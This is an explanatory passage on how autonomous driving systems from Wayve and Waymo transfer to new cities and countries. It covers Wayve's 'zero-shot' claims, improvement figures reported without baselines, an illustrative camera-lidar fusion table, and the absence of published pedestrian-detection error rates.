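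Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. By February 2026, the number of cities had passed 500 across Europe, North America and Japan, according to the investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Wayve calls this "zero-shot" driving, but the term means only that it did no extra training for a city before driving there. In slides about the first tour, Fabris divides the less familiar cities into those with no training data and those with sparse data from Wayve's partners. The shares on the slides imply that Wayve had at least some training data from more than half of the cities on the tour.

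Wayve's move from Britain to the United States comes closer to measuring how well a driving model transfers to a new country. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model drove worse at first, without any US training data. Its performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of US driving, and was close to the British level after 500 hours, which Wayve collected in eight weeks. This fits the benchmark results, in which detectors did worse in unfamiliar places and improved with data from those places.

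But we can't attribute the gain to better detection of people. The skills Autonomous Vehicle International lists for the US include reading road signs, turning right on red, merging onto freeways and turning left across traffic. A model could improve greatly at these and still mistake an unfamiliar bollard for a pedestrian. The same article reports that training on British, US and German data together improved driving in every region. Hasan and colleagues similarly found that varied images helped pedestrian detectors.

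Later figures are even harder to interpret. EVMagz reports that Wayve's system improved by as much as 275% in Japan but only 150% in Britain, and gives no starting level for either. If the measure were miles between human interventions, an increase from 4 to 15 would be a 275% gain and an increase from 40 to 100 would be a 150% gain, so the system could improve more in one country and still drive much worse there.

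### How a car can drive safely with a weak camera detector

A detector that loses accuracy in a new city may be only one of the car's sources of information. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, and Wayve's model has also taken input from all three, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

Suppose that in a new city the camera misses 20% of pedestrians and mistakes 10% of harmless objects for people. A separate lidar detector misses 10% of pedestrians and mistakes 5% of harmless objects for people. If their errors are independent, the overall rates of missed pedestrians and false alarms depend on how the car combines the two detectors' reports.

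| Rule | Pedestrians missed | Harmless objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20% | 10% |
| Lidar alone | 10% | 5% |
| Either detector is enough | 2% | 14.5% |
| Both must agree | 28% | 0.5% |

Neither way of combining them reduces both kinds of error. A car can do better by matching its response to the evidence, for example by slowing gently when one detector reports a person and braking hard only when both do. In practice, the detectors also make some of the same errors. For example, both can mistake a bollard for a person.

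Because lidar measures where solid objects are, it also lets the car avoid an object in its path without knowing what the object is, an advantage not shown in the table. A wrong label matters more when an object is beside the road and the car has to predict where it will go, as in the Tempe crash.

If the car's map already includes the bollard, the planning software can reasonably treat it as stationary, whatever score the detector gives it. Tracking removes errors that last only a frame or two, and retraining on local data reduces recurring ones. The operator can also keep its cars out of districts or weather that they handle badly. These measures all reduce crashes without improving the detector's accuracy on individual unfamiliar images.

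A low crash rate therefore doesn't contradict the large drops in performance that researchers measure when they move a detector between datasets. It also doesn't show that a cheaper car would be safe with a camera but no lidar, no detailed map and no limit on where its owner may drive.

### What the companies don't publish

Waymo (2025) describes downloadable files that list miles by location, individual crashes and comparisons with human drivers, but no error rates for the detector. Neither Waymo nor Wayve appears to publish how many pedestrians its system misses in each city, how many false pedestrians it reports, how often its cars brake when nothing is in the way, or how these figures change between the first week in a city and the hundredth. Carmakers don't routinely publish such figures for emergency braking either.

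Crash counts accumulate too slowly to substitute for logs of false detections. Waymo's overall rate is about one crash with an injured pedestrian every 39 million miles, which is more than its cars have driven in Austin and Atlanta combined. If the risk to pedestrians doubled in a new city, the increase might not show up in the crash record for years, while a doubling in false detections could show up in the first day's logs.
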